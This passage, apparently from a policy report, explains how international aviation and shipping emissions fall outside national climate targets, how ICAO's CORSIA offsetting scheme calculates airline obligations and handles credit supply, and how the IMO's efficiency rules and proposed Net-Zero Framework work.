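Neither idea settled the dispute, because more than shipping was at stake. A developing country that accepted equal duties at sea might soon face demands for equal duties on its power stations. Faber and Rensma thought any uniform scheme would need a clause denying that it set a precedent for emissions on land. Lavanya Rajamani, a scholar of international environmental law, has argued that treating countries differently should not undermine a treaty's purpose and should end when the differences between them do. An exemption for three quarters of the world's ships is hard to defend by that standard, though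 developing countries' claim that someone else should bear the cost is much easier to defend.

### From Kyoto to Paris

The UNFCCC's scientific and technical body took up the work that the Kyoto conference had asked for, comparing methods and holding expert meetings, but it never chose an attribution rule. The UNFCCC lists no reports from ICAO or the IMO between May 2005 and December 2009. After that the reports resumed, usually twice a year, and the body routinely concluded that it would continue considering the matter at a later session.

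The Paris conference of 2015 was the best chance to replace Article 2.2. A draft from early 2015 mentioned global emission targets for both sectors. By 5 December, midway through the conference, the text had been weakened to something close to Kyoto's. Under this version, countries would pursue limits or reductions through ICAO and the IMO, with a view to agreeing concrete measures. Unlike Kyoto's, the provision was not confined to industrial countries, and negotiators had not settled whether to write "shall" or "should". The draft of 9 December had no paragraph on the subject.

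The final Paris Agreement does not mention aviation, shipping, ICAO or the IMO. Deleting the paragraph avoided another fight over differentiated responsibilities, but it left the agencies without instructions from the new treaty. Both had already started work and continued it.

Three years later, governments wrote the reporting rules for the Paris Agreement in decision 18/CMA.1. If its data allow the separation, each country "should" report emissions from international aviation and from marine bunker fuel as two separate entries and "should not" include them in its national total. This is in substance the rule from before Kyoto. Developing countries already had a similar rule in their own, looser reporting guidelines, so the main change is that one set of guidelines now covers all countries.

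### Whether national targets already include these emissions

The Paris Agreement does not mention international aviation or shipping, and lawyers disagree about what that omission means. Under Article 4.4, developed countries should have "economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets". Transport & Environment, a European campaign group, published a barrister's opinion in 2021 that such targets must include international aviation and shipping.

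The argument starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, under which airlines, airports and ports are part of a country's economy. The Agreement's temperature goal depends on all human emissions, and Article 4.1 calls for a balance between global emissions and removals in the second half of the century, with no exception for transport. Paris has no equivalent of Kyoto's special article on bunker fuels, so the general rule should apply. On this view, decision 18/CMA.1 is no obstacle, because it governs how a country compiles its emissions inventory, not what it must promise to cut.

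There are also reasons to think the targets exclude bunker emissions. Governments measure progress towards their targets with those same inventories. Industrial countries had already called the targets they announced around the Copenhagen conference "economy-wide", and they generally left bunker emissions out. When treaty language is unclear, international law gives weight to what the parties do afterwards, and most of them have kept these emissions outside their targets. Article 4.2 also refers to "domestic" mitigation measures. Finally, it would be odd for governments to make such a large change by deleting a paragraph.

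The second reading seems to describe better what governments agreed to. However, nothing in the Agreement stops a country from including the emissions, and the campaigners are right that a reporting format cannot forbid it. Even if their reading prevailed, it would change less than it seems to, because Article 4.4 uses the word "should", each government sets its own target, and a country that had to add international flights to its target could loosen the target to make room. The country would still need a rule for attributing emissions to know how many tonnes to add.

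Two international courts have since given non-binding advisory opinions on climate change. Governments and national courts take such opinions seriously. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that greenhouse gas emissions count as pollution of the marine environment. States must therefore take all necessary measures to control them, and complying with the Paris Agreement is not enough. The flag state is primarily responsible for making and enforcing rules for ships. The article on pollution through the atmosphere in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also covers aircraft registered in a state.

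This gives a named government a duty for each ship, which Article 2.2 never did. But the duty falls on the country where the ship is registered, which the shipowner can change, and it again requires a serious effort rather than a result. The Marshall Islands, for example, would have to regulate the ships on its register properly but would not be accountable for a specific quantity of emissions.

The International Court of Justice followed in July 2025 with a broader opinion. It found that states have a duty under customary law, as well as under treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that they have limited freedom to choose their national targets. A state can also be responsible for failing to regulate private companies under its jurisdiction. These include airlines and shipping companies, so a government can no longer safely argue that international aviation and shipping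 emissions are solely ICAO's or the IMO's responsibility. The court did not decide whether a national target must include these emissions.

### How complete the separate reporting is

The argument for a memo item is that it keeps emissions visible even though nobody is responsible for them. This has mostly worked for industrial countries. In their 2004 inventories, 34 of them reported figures for international aviation and 25 for shipping, and some of the countries that reported no shipping figures are landlocked.

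The figures can be hard to interpret because the inventories record fuel where ships buy it. A change in where ships refuel, or in how sellers classify the sale, looks the same as a cut in emissions. Between 1990 and 2002, emissions from marine fuel sold in the United States fell by about 59%, while those in the 15 countries then in the EU rose by about 35%. The total for industrial countries hardly changed. Ships serving American ports probably did not cut their fuel use by more than half in those years.

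A larger problem was that much of the fuel was sold outside the industrial countries. Singapore and the other large refuelling ports in developing countries did not have to report every year. Industrial countries reported 204 million tonnes of emissions from international shipping in 2002, while the worldwide total in 2007 was about 870 million tonnes, according to an estimate based on ship activity. Trade grew between those years, but far too little to explain the difference.

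In *Domestic and international aviation emission inventories for the UNFCCC parties* (2024), Klenner, Muri and Strømman of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology tested the aviation figures that governments had reported. They modelled fuel use from 2019 flight data and assigned the emissions to countries. Their total for domestic and international flights was about 911 million tonnes, roughly 50% more than the reported 604 million. They also estimated emissions for dozens of poorer countries that had never published any figures.

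Much of that shortfall comes from missing reports rather than false ones. The Paris rules should gradually reduce the number of missing reports by requiring countries to report every two years, although the least developed countries and small island states can decide how often to do so.

### Joint operations under the UN Charter

Paragraph 5 of decision 2/CP.3, which gets much less attention, also excludes emissions from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations" from national totals, and countries report them separately. These operations are mostly military, such as peacekeeping, but also include humanitarian relief. Fuel for international flights and voyages was already outside the totals, so paragraph 5 mainly extends the exclusion to fuel that the forces burn inside a country, in vehicles, generators and local flights.

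The US delegation first raised the idea in the last preparatory session before Kyoto. *Climate Treaty* (1997), an internal US memo from that November, shows that the idea grew out of a Pentagon request for a blanket exemption for all military operations and training, which no other agency supported. State Department staff suggested pushing for a conference decision towards the end of the meeting, which is roughly what happened. They thought a decision would attract less notice than a clause in the treaty.

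The stated reason was that no country should hesitate to join a peacekeeping or relief operation because it might exceed its emissions limit. This is a serious argument. Suppose a small country is close to its limit and its share of a mission would add 200,000 tonnes. Counting those tonnes against its limit would discourage it from joining a mission that benefits everyone and that other governments want it to join.

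The scope of the exclusion is disputed. Stuart Eizenstat, who led the US delegation, told the Senate in *Eizenstat Prepared Testimony on Kyoto Protocol* (1998) that it covered operations authorised by the Security Council, such as Desert Storm, and operations that the United States starts under the Charter without express authorisation, such as Grenada. NCPA, a US think tank that opposed the treaty, read the same words as exempting only UN-approved operations, and gave Grenada as an example of a non-exempt operation. The UN General Assembly had called the 1983 invasion of Grenada a flagrant violation of international law, so Eizenstat's reading depends on a broad interpretation of "pursuant to". The decision doesn't name anyone to settle such disagreements, and in practice each government classifies its own operations.

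Emissions from military bases and training at home stayed in the national total, although critics later described the result as a general military exemption. Environment, Law, and History's *National security and climate change* (2022) quotes Burkely Hermann of the National Security Archive, who reviewed the US documents and found that the exemptions were narrower than either the Pentagon or the critics would have liked.

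The paragraph ends by assigning all remaining emissions to the national totals "of one or more Parties involved". The wording is loose, and it changed slightly late in the talks. The draft of 8 December, UNFCCC's *Methodological issues related to a protocol or another legal instrument* (1997), refers to emissions from "other operations", while the final text refers to "other emissions related to operations". Both versions require the emissions to be counted and let the participants decide who counts them. Eizenstat gave the example of US forces training in another NATO country, where the two governments could agree on the accounting without having to buy or sell emission permits.

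If the countries involved cannot agree on how to divide the emissions, the US fact sheet says that the country where they occur reports them. For example, if a joint exercise by three countries emits 90,000 tonnes on the territory of one of them, the three could report 30,000 tonnes each, or one could report the full amount. Without an agreement, the host reports all 90,000. Under Kyoto, this brought the emissions under a limit if the host was an industrial country. If the host was a developing country, its total had no limit, so the emissions were again left uncapped.

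Governments also cared about the split for reasons that had little to do with fairness. According to the 1997 memo, the Pentagon wanted emissions from American bases abroad to count as American. The bases had shrunk since 1990, Kyoto's baseline year, so counting them would have made the US target easier to meet, though other countries might have welcomed the move as the United States taking responsibility.

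This exclusion is a closer legal parallel to a shared computing facility than ships and aircraft are, because it covers operations that states deliberately carry out together. The reason for it would also apply almost unchanged, since negotiators might not want a joint AI centre's compute to count against its members' own quotas. One large difference is that a separate allowance would limit the facility's compute, while paragraph 5 sets no limit on the operations it excludes.

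It is also hard to find out how much multilateral operations emit. GHG Institute's *CRF Tables*, a training course for people who review national inventories, explains that countries report the total for these operations as a memo item but give the underlying fuel data only if their confidentiality rules allow it. Another GHG Institute lesson, *International Bunker Fuels and Multilateral Operation*, teaches reviewers to ask how a country separated this fuel from other military fuel, but they have little means of checking the answer without the fuel data.

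The Paris Agreement has not clearly changed this. Grist's *U.S. military no longer automatically exempt from emissions targets under Paris deal* reported in 2015 that countries would not be obliged to cut military emissions, but that these emissions would no longer be automatically exempt. The reporting tables that governments later adopted for the Agreement still have a memo item for multilateral operations.

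## Aviation: how ICAO's offsetting scheme CORSIA works and what it has delivered

ICAO took 19 years after the Kyoto Protocol to adopt a measure that makes airlines pay for emissions from international flights, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). No airline received a bill for another nine years. Airlines have to buy offset credits for part of the growth in their emissions, but CORSIA does not limit how much they emit. Each credit certifies that someone else has avoided or removed a tonne of CO2.

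### From Kyoto to the 2016 resolution

The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to work through ICAO on aviation emissions but gave the agency no deadline. In 2004 ICAO's Assembly, where every member state has one vote, gave up on creating a worldwide emissions trading system under a separate treaty. In 2010 it set a goal of keeping net emissions from international flights at their 2020 level, without agreeing on how to meet it. Much of the pressure to agree on a method came from the EU, which brought foreign airlines into its own carbon market in 2012. The Assembly agreed in 2013 to design a global scheme and adopted CORSIA in October 2016.

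The 2010 goal applies to net emissions, so airlines can emit more than they did in 2020 if they pay for an equal cut elsewhere. It doesn't require fewer flights or cleaner aircraft. It also let governments avoid arguing over which country each tonne of emissions belongs to, because airlines must buy the credits.

### Which flights count

CORSIA applies to a flight only if the countries at both ends take part. Every airline on a route is treated the same, wherever it is based, so states can have different duties without giving any airline an advantage over a competitor on that route. Flights from Paris to New York are covered for both Air France and Delta, while flights from Delhi to London are exempt until the end of 2026 for both Air India and British Airways, because India has not joined.

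The current rules are in ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 17* (2025), which contains the text of the resolution the Assembly adopted that autumn.

| Phase | Years | Participating states | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2021–2023 | Volunteers | 2019 emissions |
| First | 2024–2026 | Volunteers | 85% of 2019 emissions |
| Second | 2027–2035 | States with a large share of traffic, plus volunteers | 85% of 2019 emissions |

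The number of participating states rose from 88 in 2021 to 126 in 2024 and 130 in 2026. Joining is voluntary for governments, but once a state joins, its airlines owe credits, which is why news reports often call the first phase mandatory.

From 2027 a state has to take part if it had more than 0.5% of international air traffic in 2018, or if it was among the states with the most traffic that together made up 90% of the total. ICAO measures traffic in revenue tonne-kilometres (one tonne of paying load carried one kilometre). The least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer, and a volunteer can leave at the start of any year if it gives notice by the previous 30 June. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026) puts the number of participating states in 2027 at 134, out of 193 ICAO members.

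Smaller exemptions cover airlines that emit less than 10,000 tonnes a year on international flights, aircraft below 5.7 tonnes, and humanitarian, medical and firefighting flights. New airlines are also exempt for up to three years. ICAO does not require the airlines inside the scheme to offset any of the exempt emissions. Total net emissions could therefore rise above the 2020 level through growth on exempt routes, even if every airline complied and every credit were genuine.

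### How the pandemic changed the baseline

The baseline is the level of emissions that airlines can produce without owing credits. In 2016 governments set it at the average of 2019 and 2020. The pandemic then grounded most of the world's fleet and lowered that average to roughly 30% below the 2019 level, so airlines would have owed credits just for returning to normal.

In June 2020 ICAO's Council, a group of 36 member states, dropped 2020 from the calculation for the pilot phase. The 2022 Assembly then settled on 85% of 2019 emissions for the years from 2024 to 2035. Each year ICAO compares the baseline with actual emissions to get the sector growth factor:

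sector growth factor = (emissions on covered routes this year − baseline) ÷ emissions on covered routes this year

The growth factor is the share of a year's emissions above the baseline. According to ICAO's *CORSIA Annual Sector's Growth Factor (SGF)* (2025), airlines emitted 361.16 million tonnes on covered routes in 2024, against a baseline of 305.52 million. Dividing the difference of 55.64 million tonnes by 361.16 million gives a factor of 0.15405257.

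Since 305.52 million tonnes is 85% of the 2019 figure, airlines must have emitted 359.4 million tonnes on the same routes in 2019. Emissions in 2024 were therefore only half a per cent higher than before the pandemic, so the amount airlines must offset depends almost entirely on which baseline governments picked.

| Baseline | Free emissions in 2024 (million tonnes) | Emissions to offset (million tonnes) |
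|---|---|---|
| 2019, as in the pilot phase | 359.4 | 1.7 |
| 85% of 2019, the current rule | 305.5 | 55.6 |
| About 70% of 2019, close to the original rule | 252 | 110 |

So the 2022 decision was much stricter than the pilot-phase rule, and about half as strict as what governments had agreed in 2016.

When a state joins, ICAO adds its routes to both the current year's emissions and the baseline. The new member therefore adds only its emissions growth since 2019, plus 15% of its 2019 emissions, to the total to be offset. If its traffic has grown more slowly than average, joining lowers the factor for everyone else.

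### What one airline owes

The full formula has two parts, one for the growth of the sector and one for the airline's own growth:

credits owed = (sector weight × airline's covered emissions × sector growth factor) + (individual weight × airline's covered emissions × airline's growth factor)

Until the end of 2032 the sector weight is 100% and the individual weight is zero, so the second part drops out. An airline that emitted 10 million tonnes on covered routes in 2024 owes

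10,000,000 × 0.15405257 = 1,540,526 credits.

Credits cost about $12 to $13 in November 2026, so the bill for that year would be $18.5 million to $20 million. The airline can reduce it by using fuels that ICAO has certified as lower-emission.

The airline's past emissions do not affect this result. A carrier that doubled its emissions from 5 to 10 million tonnes since 2019 owes the same as one that cut them from 11 to 10 million. This helps fast-growing airlines, many of them in developing countries, at the expense of older ones. From 2033 the individual weight rises to 15%. With the 2024 sector factor, the first carrier would then owe 2.17 million credits and the second 1.41 million. The 2016 resolution had set the individual weight at a minimum of 20% from 2030 and 70% from 2033, but the 2022 Assembly reduced both figures.

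The formula also weakens the incentive to save fuel. If the airline in the example emits one more tonne of CO2, the sector owes one more credit because the baseline is fixed. But the formula spreads that credit over all airlines in proportion to their emissions, so the airline buys only about 0.18 of it and its competitors buy the rest. At $12.50 a credit, burning an extra tonne of jet fuel costs the airline about $7 in credits, while the fuel costs many hundreds of dollars.

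### Why the country that sells a credit has to be debited

A typical credit comes from a project that gives families cleaner cooking stoves or protects a forest. The developer estimates what emissions would have been without the project and subtracts what they were with it. A crediting programme approved by ICAO then issues the developer one credit for each tonne of the difference. An airline that uses a credit cancels it in a public registry so that nobody can use it again.

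Cancelling a credit stops a second airline from using it, but the country where the project is based can still count the same cut. If a stove project reduces emissions, for example, the country's national total falls too. To prevent this double counting, the government signs a letter of authorisation, which allows the project to sell its credits for use under CORSIA and commits the government to a corresponding adjustment. The government makes this adjustment by adding the tonnes back in its climate accounts.

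Suppose a country has a target of 100 million tonnes and is on course to emit 101 million. A stove project saves 1 million tonnes and sells the credits to an airline that has emitted 1 million tonnes above its free share.

| Million tonnes | No adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| National total after the project | 100 | 100 |
| Added back for credits sold | 0 | 1 |
| Figure compared with the target | 100 | 101 |
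| Further cut the country must make | 0 | 1 |
| Country's final emissions | 100 | 99 |
| Airline's emissions | 1 | 1 |
| Combined emissions | 101 | 100 |

In the first column, the same cut counts toward both the country's target and the airline's obligation, so an extra million tonnes enters the atmosphere. The adjustment prevents this because the country must then make another cut to meet its target.

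When one country sells an emissions reduction to another, the seller adds the tonnes to its accounts and the buyer subtracts them, so the two entries cancel out. An airline's international emissions are not in any national total, so when an airline buys a reduction, no country makes the matching subtraction. The seller's addition is the only entry for the airline's tonnes in any country's climate accounts.

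CORSIA therefore closes a small part of the accountability gap. For each tonne that an airline offsets with a properly authorised credit, the government that hosted the stove project adds a tonne to its own emissions count, though it may have no connection with the flight. This only matters if that government's target is tight. If the country in the example had a target of 120 million tonnes, it could add back the million and still have no reason to cut emissions.

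### What airlines have had to offset so far

Airlines owed no credits for the pilot phase because international traffic on covered routes stayed below its 2019 level for all three years, so the growth factor never rose above zero. The factor was first positive in 2024 (ICAO, *CORSIA Newsletter*, December 2025). If governments had kept the original baseline, airlines would probably have owed credits by 2023, when traffic had largely recovered.

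The pilot phase produced good data. ICAO's *Airlines set to receive first carbon offsetting requirements* reports that 128 states submitted figures for 2024 covering 99% of emissions, and that ICAO estimated the rest for ten more states. These data are much better than the memo items in national inventories.

Airlines have until the end of January 2028 to cancel their credits for the first phase. Estimates of how many they will need come mostly from IATA, the airlines' own association, which is campaigning for more credits and so has an interest in showing that they are scarce. In October 2026 it estimated 169.5 to 214.8 million, a figure republished in ATC News' *CORSIA* (2026). It had estimated 200 to 250 million a month earlier, and the drop is partly because geopolitical disruption has reduced traffic. Chris Leeds, head of carbon market development at the bank Standard Chartered, gave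 a similar estimate from outside the industry, telling Reuters in November 2026 that the first phase would create demand for up to 200 million.

The supply of credits is far behind demand. By August 2026 governments had issued 42 letters of authorisation covering about 72 million credits, some of which existed only in monitoring reports, according to the IATA figures in ATC News' *CORSIA EEU Supply is Growing but not Fast Enough* (2026). By late October about 43 million credits had the label that makes them usable under CORSIA, or 20 to 25% of what IATA thinks airlines will need. Reuters similarly reported, from ICAO data and interviews with more than two dozen people in the sector, that supply would meet at most a quarter of demand and that only 11 countries were in a position to provide any credits (Jessop and Twidale, *First global airline emissions scheme faces 'a litmus test'*, 2026).

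One cause of the shortage is bureaucratic. Brazil told Reuters that it had not begun authorising projects because it was still finalising its rules, and Japan, whose airlines are major buyers, blamed a lack of administrative capacity in some of the selling countries. The other cause is the corresponding adjustment, which makes some developing countries wary of selling too many credits too quickly in case they need the reductions for their own targets. A government that sells a reduction for $12 may later have to replace it with one that costs $40. This caution suggests that at least some governments take the adjustment seriously.

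Airlines have been slow as well. Reuters examined the filings of ten leading airline groups and found that most did not disclose how many credits they expected to need or had already secured. Singapore Airlines had started buying, while Air France-KLM had bought none. The consultancy Roland Berger estimates that compliance will cost airlines $3.6 billion to $9 billion, or 5 to 12% of the industry's projected profits for 2026, if credits cost $20 to $50 each.

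IATA wants to close the gap by getting governments to sign more letters. In September 2025 it joined other industry groups in urging all governments to act (*Joint Statement at the 42nd ICAO Assembly*, published by the European airline association A4E, 2025). It then launched an alliance that aims to make 225 to 250 million credits available by spring 2027 (IATA, 2026). To reach that from October's level, suppliers would have to add, in about half a year, over four times as many credits as they had labelled until then. ICAO has since joined the alliance (IATA, *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply*). ICAO decides which credits are good enough and now also helps to increase their supply, and these two roles may conflict if the shortage lasts.

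### How much of aviation's emissions this reaches

International flights emitted 597 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, according to an ICAO figure quoted in Offset8 Capital's *CORSIA in 2025*. That total breaks down as follows:

| International flights in 2024 | Million tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the offsetting rules | 236 | 40% |
| Covered, but within the free baseline | 306 | 51% |
| Covered and above the baseline | 56 | 9% |

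Airlines have to offset only the emissions in the last row. If every credit they buy really offsets a tonne, net emissions for the year would be about 541 million tonnes. For the whole first phase, IATA's range of 169.5 to 214.8 million tonnes is also about a tenth of what international flights will have emitted in the three years.

The share should grow. China, India and Brazil will enter the scheme for the first time in 2027 (Aslam 2026, *The Airline Industry Has a $3 Billion Carbon Problem*), and IATA expects CORSIA to cover about 85% of emissions from then on. Covered flights are those on participating routes, though, and most of their emissions may still need no offsetting. The growth factor determines how much airlines must offset, and it rises quickly with traffic. If emissions on covered routes rise to 20% above their 2019 level, the factor will be about 0.29, nearly double the 2024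 value. In 2022 the campaign group Transport & Environment calculated that airlines would have to offset 22% of all international aviation emissions in 2030.

### Who makes the airlines pay

ICAO publishes the growth factor and the list of eligible credits but cannot fine an airline. Governments administer and enforce the scheme. Each airline reports to one state, normally the one that licensed it. That state checks the airline's emissions, multiplies them by the growth factor and tells the airline how much it must offset.

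Each state needs a law that defines which credits count and requires airlines to cancel enough of them in a public registry and send the state a verified report, according to a legal brief by the consultancy Climate Focus (2026). The law also needs a penalty. Britain has proposed £100 for every tonne an airline fails to offset, around ten times the current price of a credit. At that rate, an airline with the obligation in the example above would owe £154 million for ignoring the 2024 requirement. Japan says its airlines could face a fine but has not given an amount, and other governments are still writing their rules.

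Governments have a working rule for attributing international aviation emissions. ICAO's system assigns every airline to a state, and through the airlines almost every tonne of emissions. But governments never agreed to add those tonnes to the state's national total. A government that fails to enforce CORSIA breaks a commitment to ICAO, but it doesn't miss a climate target, and it has no duty to make up the tonnes its airlines didn't offset.

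The rules also leave room to relax the obligation. Under the resolution, the Council must work out safeguards against an "inappropriate economic burden" on aviation, and a severe shortage of credits would be an obvious reason to use them. Governments would have a precedent, since they changed the baseline twice in two years during the pandemic. ICAO says implementation is on track, but it declined to discuss with Reuters what would happen if credits ran out.

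### Where the United States, China and India stand

The United States volunteered for CORSIA from the start. The scheme is based on the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, so US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement did not remove US airlines from CORSIA. The US government's current support is harder to judge. It submitted none of the papers on CORSIA that ICAO lists for the 2025 Assembly. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a voluntary emissions reporting programme for airlines in 2019, but requiring them to buy credits would need a firmer legal basis. United and American have both complained about the supply of credits, which suggests that they expect to need them.

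China stayed out of the two voluntary phases and entered formal reservations to earlier ICAO climate resolutions. In its paper for the 2025 Assembly, China said market-based measures, particularly CORSIA, were important for decarbonising aviation, but asked for the 85% baseline to be revised through future reviews. After the Assembly approved its reports, the Chinese delegation made a statement that ATAG, the aviation industry group, took as a sign of a much more open attitude to CORSIA and ICAO's long-term goal, but China's request to revise the baseline still stands.

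India is also waiting to join until participation becomes compulsory. Its 2025 paper addressed how to divide emissions and obligations when airlines merge or split, and didn't challenge the scheme itself. This suggests that India expects to apply the rules.

Even in CORSIA's compulsory second phase, a government that cannot or will not follow the standard can notify ICAO under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention that its own practice differs. Neither China nor India has had to enforce an offsetting requirement yet, and their first deadline for cancelling credits comes only after the 2027–2029 period. Whether the second phase works will depend largely on those two countries and the United States.

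### Whether the credits represent real cuts

The number of credits a project earns depends on an estimate of what emissions would have been without it. If a stove developer assumes that families would have burned twice as much wood as they really would have, the project earns credits for cuts that nobody made. Overestimates of this kind are common. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) reviewed studies of more than 2,000 projects and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions, with a figure of 11% for cooking stoves.

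ICAO replies that its criteria, which cover both the quality of the reduction and double counting, keep bad credits out. Its Council approves crediting programmes on the advice of a technical body. The criteria appear strict. The trading house Trafigura says that only about 5% of existing credits qualify for schemes like CORSIA. Cicada, a stove developer in Zimbabwe, had buyers lined up for around a million credits, but ICAO's advisers raised technical concerns and CORSIA has not accepted the credits. Probst and colleagues studied older projects, most of which would not qualify, so their 16% figure can't simply be applied to the credits that airlines will use. But nobody has yet shown how much better the eligible credits are, and stoves and forests remain typical sources.

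The corresponding adjustment offers some protection even when a credit is worthless. Suppose the stove project in the earlier example saved nothing. The country's total is then 101 million tonnes, the adjustment raises it to 102 million, and the government has to cut 2 million to meet its target of 100 million. The selling country makes up for the bad credit with its own cuts, so the credit doesn't increase total emissions. This gives governments a reason to check a project before signing a letter. The protection works only if the target forces real cuts, and many countries have targets they would meet anyway.

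Transport & Environment's *UN body ICAO hails empty goal and cheap offsetting scheme* objects to both the quality and the low price of the credits. It calculated that offsetting would add only €1.70 to a ticket from Europe to the United States, too little to make airlines switch to cleaner fuel, however good the credits are. Cheap, genuine credits would still help the climate, but they would not reduce aviation's own emissions, and the supply of cheap cuts will shrink as other sectors and countries need them for their own targets.

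Airlines respond that one worldwide scheme is better than a patchwork of national ones, and that it sends money to poorer countries. IATA's *Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework* estimates that the scheme could raise up to $120 billion for climate projects by the time it ends. ICAO similarly argues against regional charges, including the EU's plan to extend its carbon market to more flights, because airlines could pay twice for the same tonne of emissions. Both arguments have some force. A project that actually replaces wood stoves, for example, also improves people's health and saves them fuel.

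IATA's claim about results is weaker. It says CORSIA will have "mitigated" about 200 million tonnes by the end of 2026, which is roughly the offsetting obligation airlines will have accumulated by then. Only 43 million labelled credits existed in October, so most of the cuts meant to match those tonnes had not yet reached the market as usable credits. Airlines have another year to find them.

### The 2050 goal

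The 2022 Assembly also adopted a "collective long-term global aspirational goal" of net-zero CO2 emissions from international aviation by 2050. Resolution A41-21, reprinted in ICAO's *Assembly Resolutions in Force as of 7 October 2022* (2023), sets this goal but gives individual states no specific obligations to cut emissions. Each state contributes according to its own circumstances and within its own timeframe.

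A shared net-zero goal for 2050 can guide decisions even if nobody enforces it, because aircraft stay in service for decades and fuel plants need long-term investors. It was probably also the only version that China and other sceptical governments would allow. But ICAO has no scheme that runs to 2050. CORSIA ends in 2035, and the ICAO Council has to review by the end of 2032 whether to extend it, improve it or shut it down. If international flights still emit 600 million tonnes of CO2 in 2050 and nobody removes an equal amount, governments will have collectively missed the goal without any one of them breaking a commitment.

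## Shipping: the IMO's targets and the stalled Net-Zero Framework

In 2023, a year after ICAO set a net-zero date for aviation, the IMO set one for shipping, but it has no equivalent of CORSIA in force. Its binding rules push ships to burn less fuel for the distance they sail, but don't charge them for their emissions or limit shipping's total emissions. In April 2025 governments approved the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to charge ships for what they emit. They put off adopting it that October, and in December 2026 they agreed to negotiate a different text.

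### Efficiency rules and long-term targets

In September 1997, three months before the Kyoto conference, a conference on ship pollution asked the IMO to study CO2. The IMO took another 14 years to adopt a binding rule, largely because governments disagreed about whether developing countries' ships should have to follow one.

In July 2011 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee failed to reach consensus on an efficiency rule for new ships and adopted it by a vote of 49 to 5, with China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among the five. The rule set a design limit for ships built from 2013 onwards, in grams of CO2 per tonne of capacity per nautical mile. The limit tightened in steps until most new ships had to emit about 30% less by this measure than those of the 2000s. Opponents won one concession, which let a ship's flag state waive the limit for up to four years. Existing ships only had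 to carry an energy-saving plan, which didn't have to include a target.

The limit may have become somewhat less effective over time. IMO's *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session* summarises an analysis of container ships that found each step brought a smaller extra gain, possibly because designers who had once beaten the limit comfortably were now only just meeting it.

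Since 2023, existing ships have also received a yearly grade from A to E, usually based on their CO2 emissions divided by the product of capacity and distance. After one E or three Ds in a row, the company has to write an improvement plan, but the IMO's rule doesn't impose a fine. The grade is also noisy. In a case study that the Cook Islands and others sent to the committee, seasonal weather changed one cargo ship's result by up to 45%.

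Alongside these rules, the IMO has adopted two strategies, whose targets all use 2008 as the base year.

| | 2018 strategy | 2023 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 per unit of transport | At least 40% lower by 2030, aiming for 70% by 2050 | At least 40% lower by 2030 |
| Total greenhouse gases | At least 50% lower by 2050 | At least 20% lower by 2030, 70% by 2040, net zero by or around 2050 |

The figures for 2030 and 2040 in the second row are "indicative checkpoints". In *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, Schuler (2026) describes the missing charge as the means of carrying out the 2023 strategy. Without such a measure, the strategy is only a resolution, and no government or company breaks a rule if shipping misses a checkpoint.

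### Falling intensity, steady emissions

The IMO's latest progress figure for the first row of that table, announced on 4 December 2026, puts the average carbon intensity of international shipping in 2025 at 33.1% below the 2008 level, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). The figure is "supply-based", meaning it divides emissions by what ships could have carried, so a half-empty ship scores as well as a full one, or slightly better because it is lighter.

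Total emissions depend on traffic as well:

total emissions = carbon intensity × transport work

Intensity is at 66.9% of its 2008 level, so a 49.5% increase in transport work would bring emissions back to their 2008 level. Seaborne trade, measured in tonnes times distance, has grown by roughly half since 2008, cancelling most or all of the emissions reduction from lower intensity.

None of the available emissions totals shows a fall close to one-third. The Fourth IMO GHG Study found that carbon intensity in 2018 was about 21% below 2008 by the supply-based measure, while total emissions were only about 10% lower. Between 2012 and 2018, CO2 from voyages between countries rose from 701 to 740 million tonnes. Reported fuel use by large ships was 213 million tonnes in 2019 and 211 million in 2023, which is around 670 million tonnes of CO2 in both years. These series can't be joined into one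 because they cover slightly different sets of ships. The IMO began a fifth study in 2026, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 84) Concluded in London* (2026), which should give a more consistent total.

Shipping could therefore meet its 2030 intensity target but miss its target for total emissions. Increasing the cut in intensity from 33.1% to 40% requires intensity to fall by about 2% a year, close to its pace since 2018. But if transport work in 2030 is 50% higher than in 2008, a 40% cut in intensity would leave emissions only 10% lower (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9), short of the 20% checkpoint.

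### What the Net-Zero Framework would do

The framework approved in April 2025 is a draft new chapter of Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Annex VI contains the treaty's air pollution rules. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025) describes the framework as the first to combine mandatory emissions limits with emissions pricing across a whole industry. It would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tons, which produce about 85% of international shipping's CO2.

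The framework would regulate the fuel ships use. Each year a ship's operator would calculate the ship's greenhouse gas fuel intensity, in grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule of energy used. CO2 equivalent includes methane and nitrous oxide, weighted by how much they warm the climate. The calculation also covers emissions from producing the fuel, so hydrogen made from coal would not count as clean.

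The operator would compare the result with two limits that tighten every year. Both are set as percentages below the 2008 average of 93.3 grams. The looser limit, the base target, is 4% below that average in 2028 and 30% in 2035. The stricter one, the direct compliance target, is 17% below it in 2028 and 43% in 2035.

A ship that misses a limit has to buy remedial units, each covering a tonne of CO2 equivalent. Units cost $100 for emissions between the two limits and $380 for emissions above the base target, a price that Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026) describes as a penalty. A ship that does better than the stricter limit earns surplus units, which it can save or sell to ships above the base target. The two prices apply for the first three years, and governments would set later ones in a review.

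The money would go into a new IMO fund, which would reward ships for using fuels with very low emissions and help developing countries adapt, whereas CORSIA has no such fund.

### One ship's year under the framework

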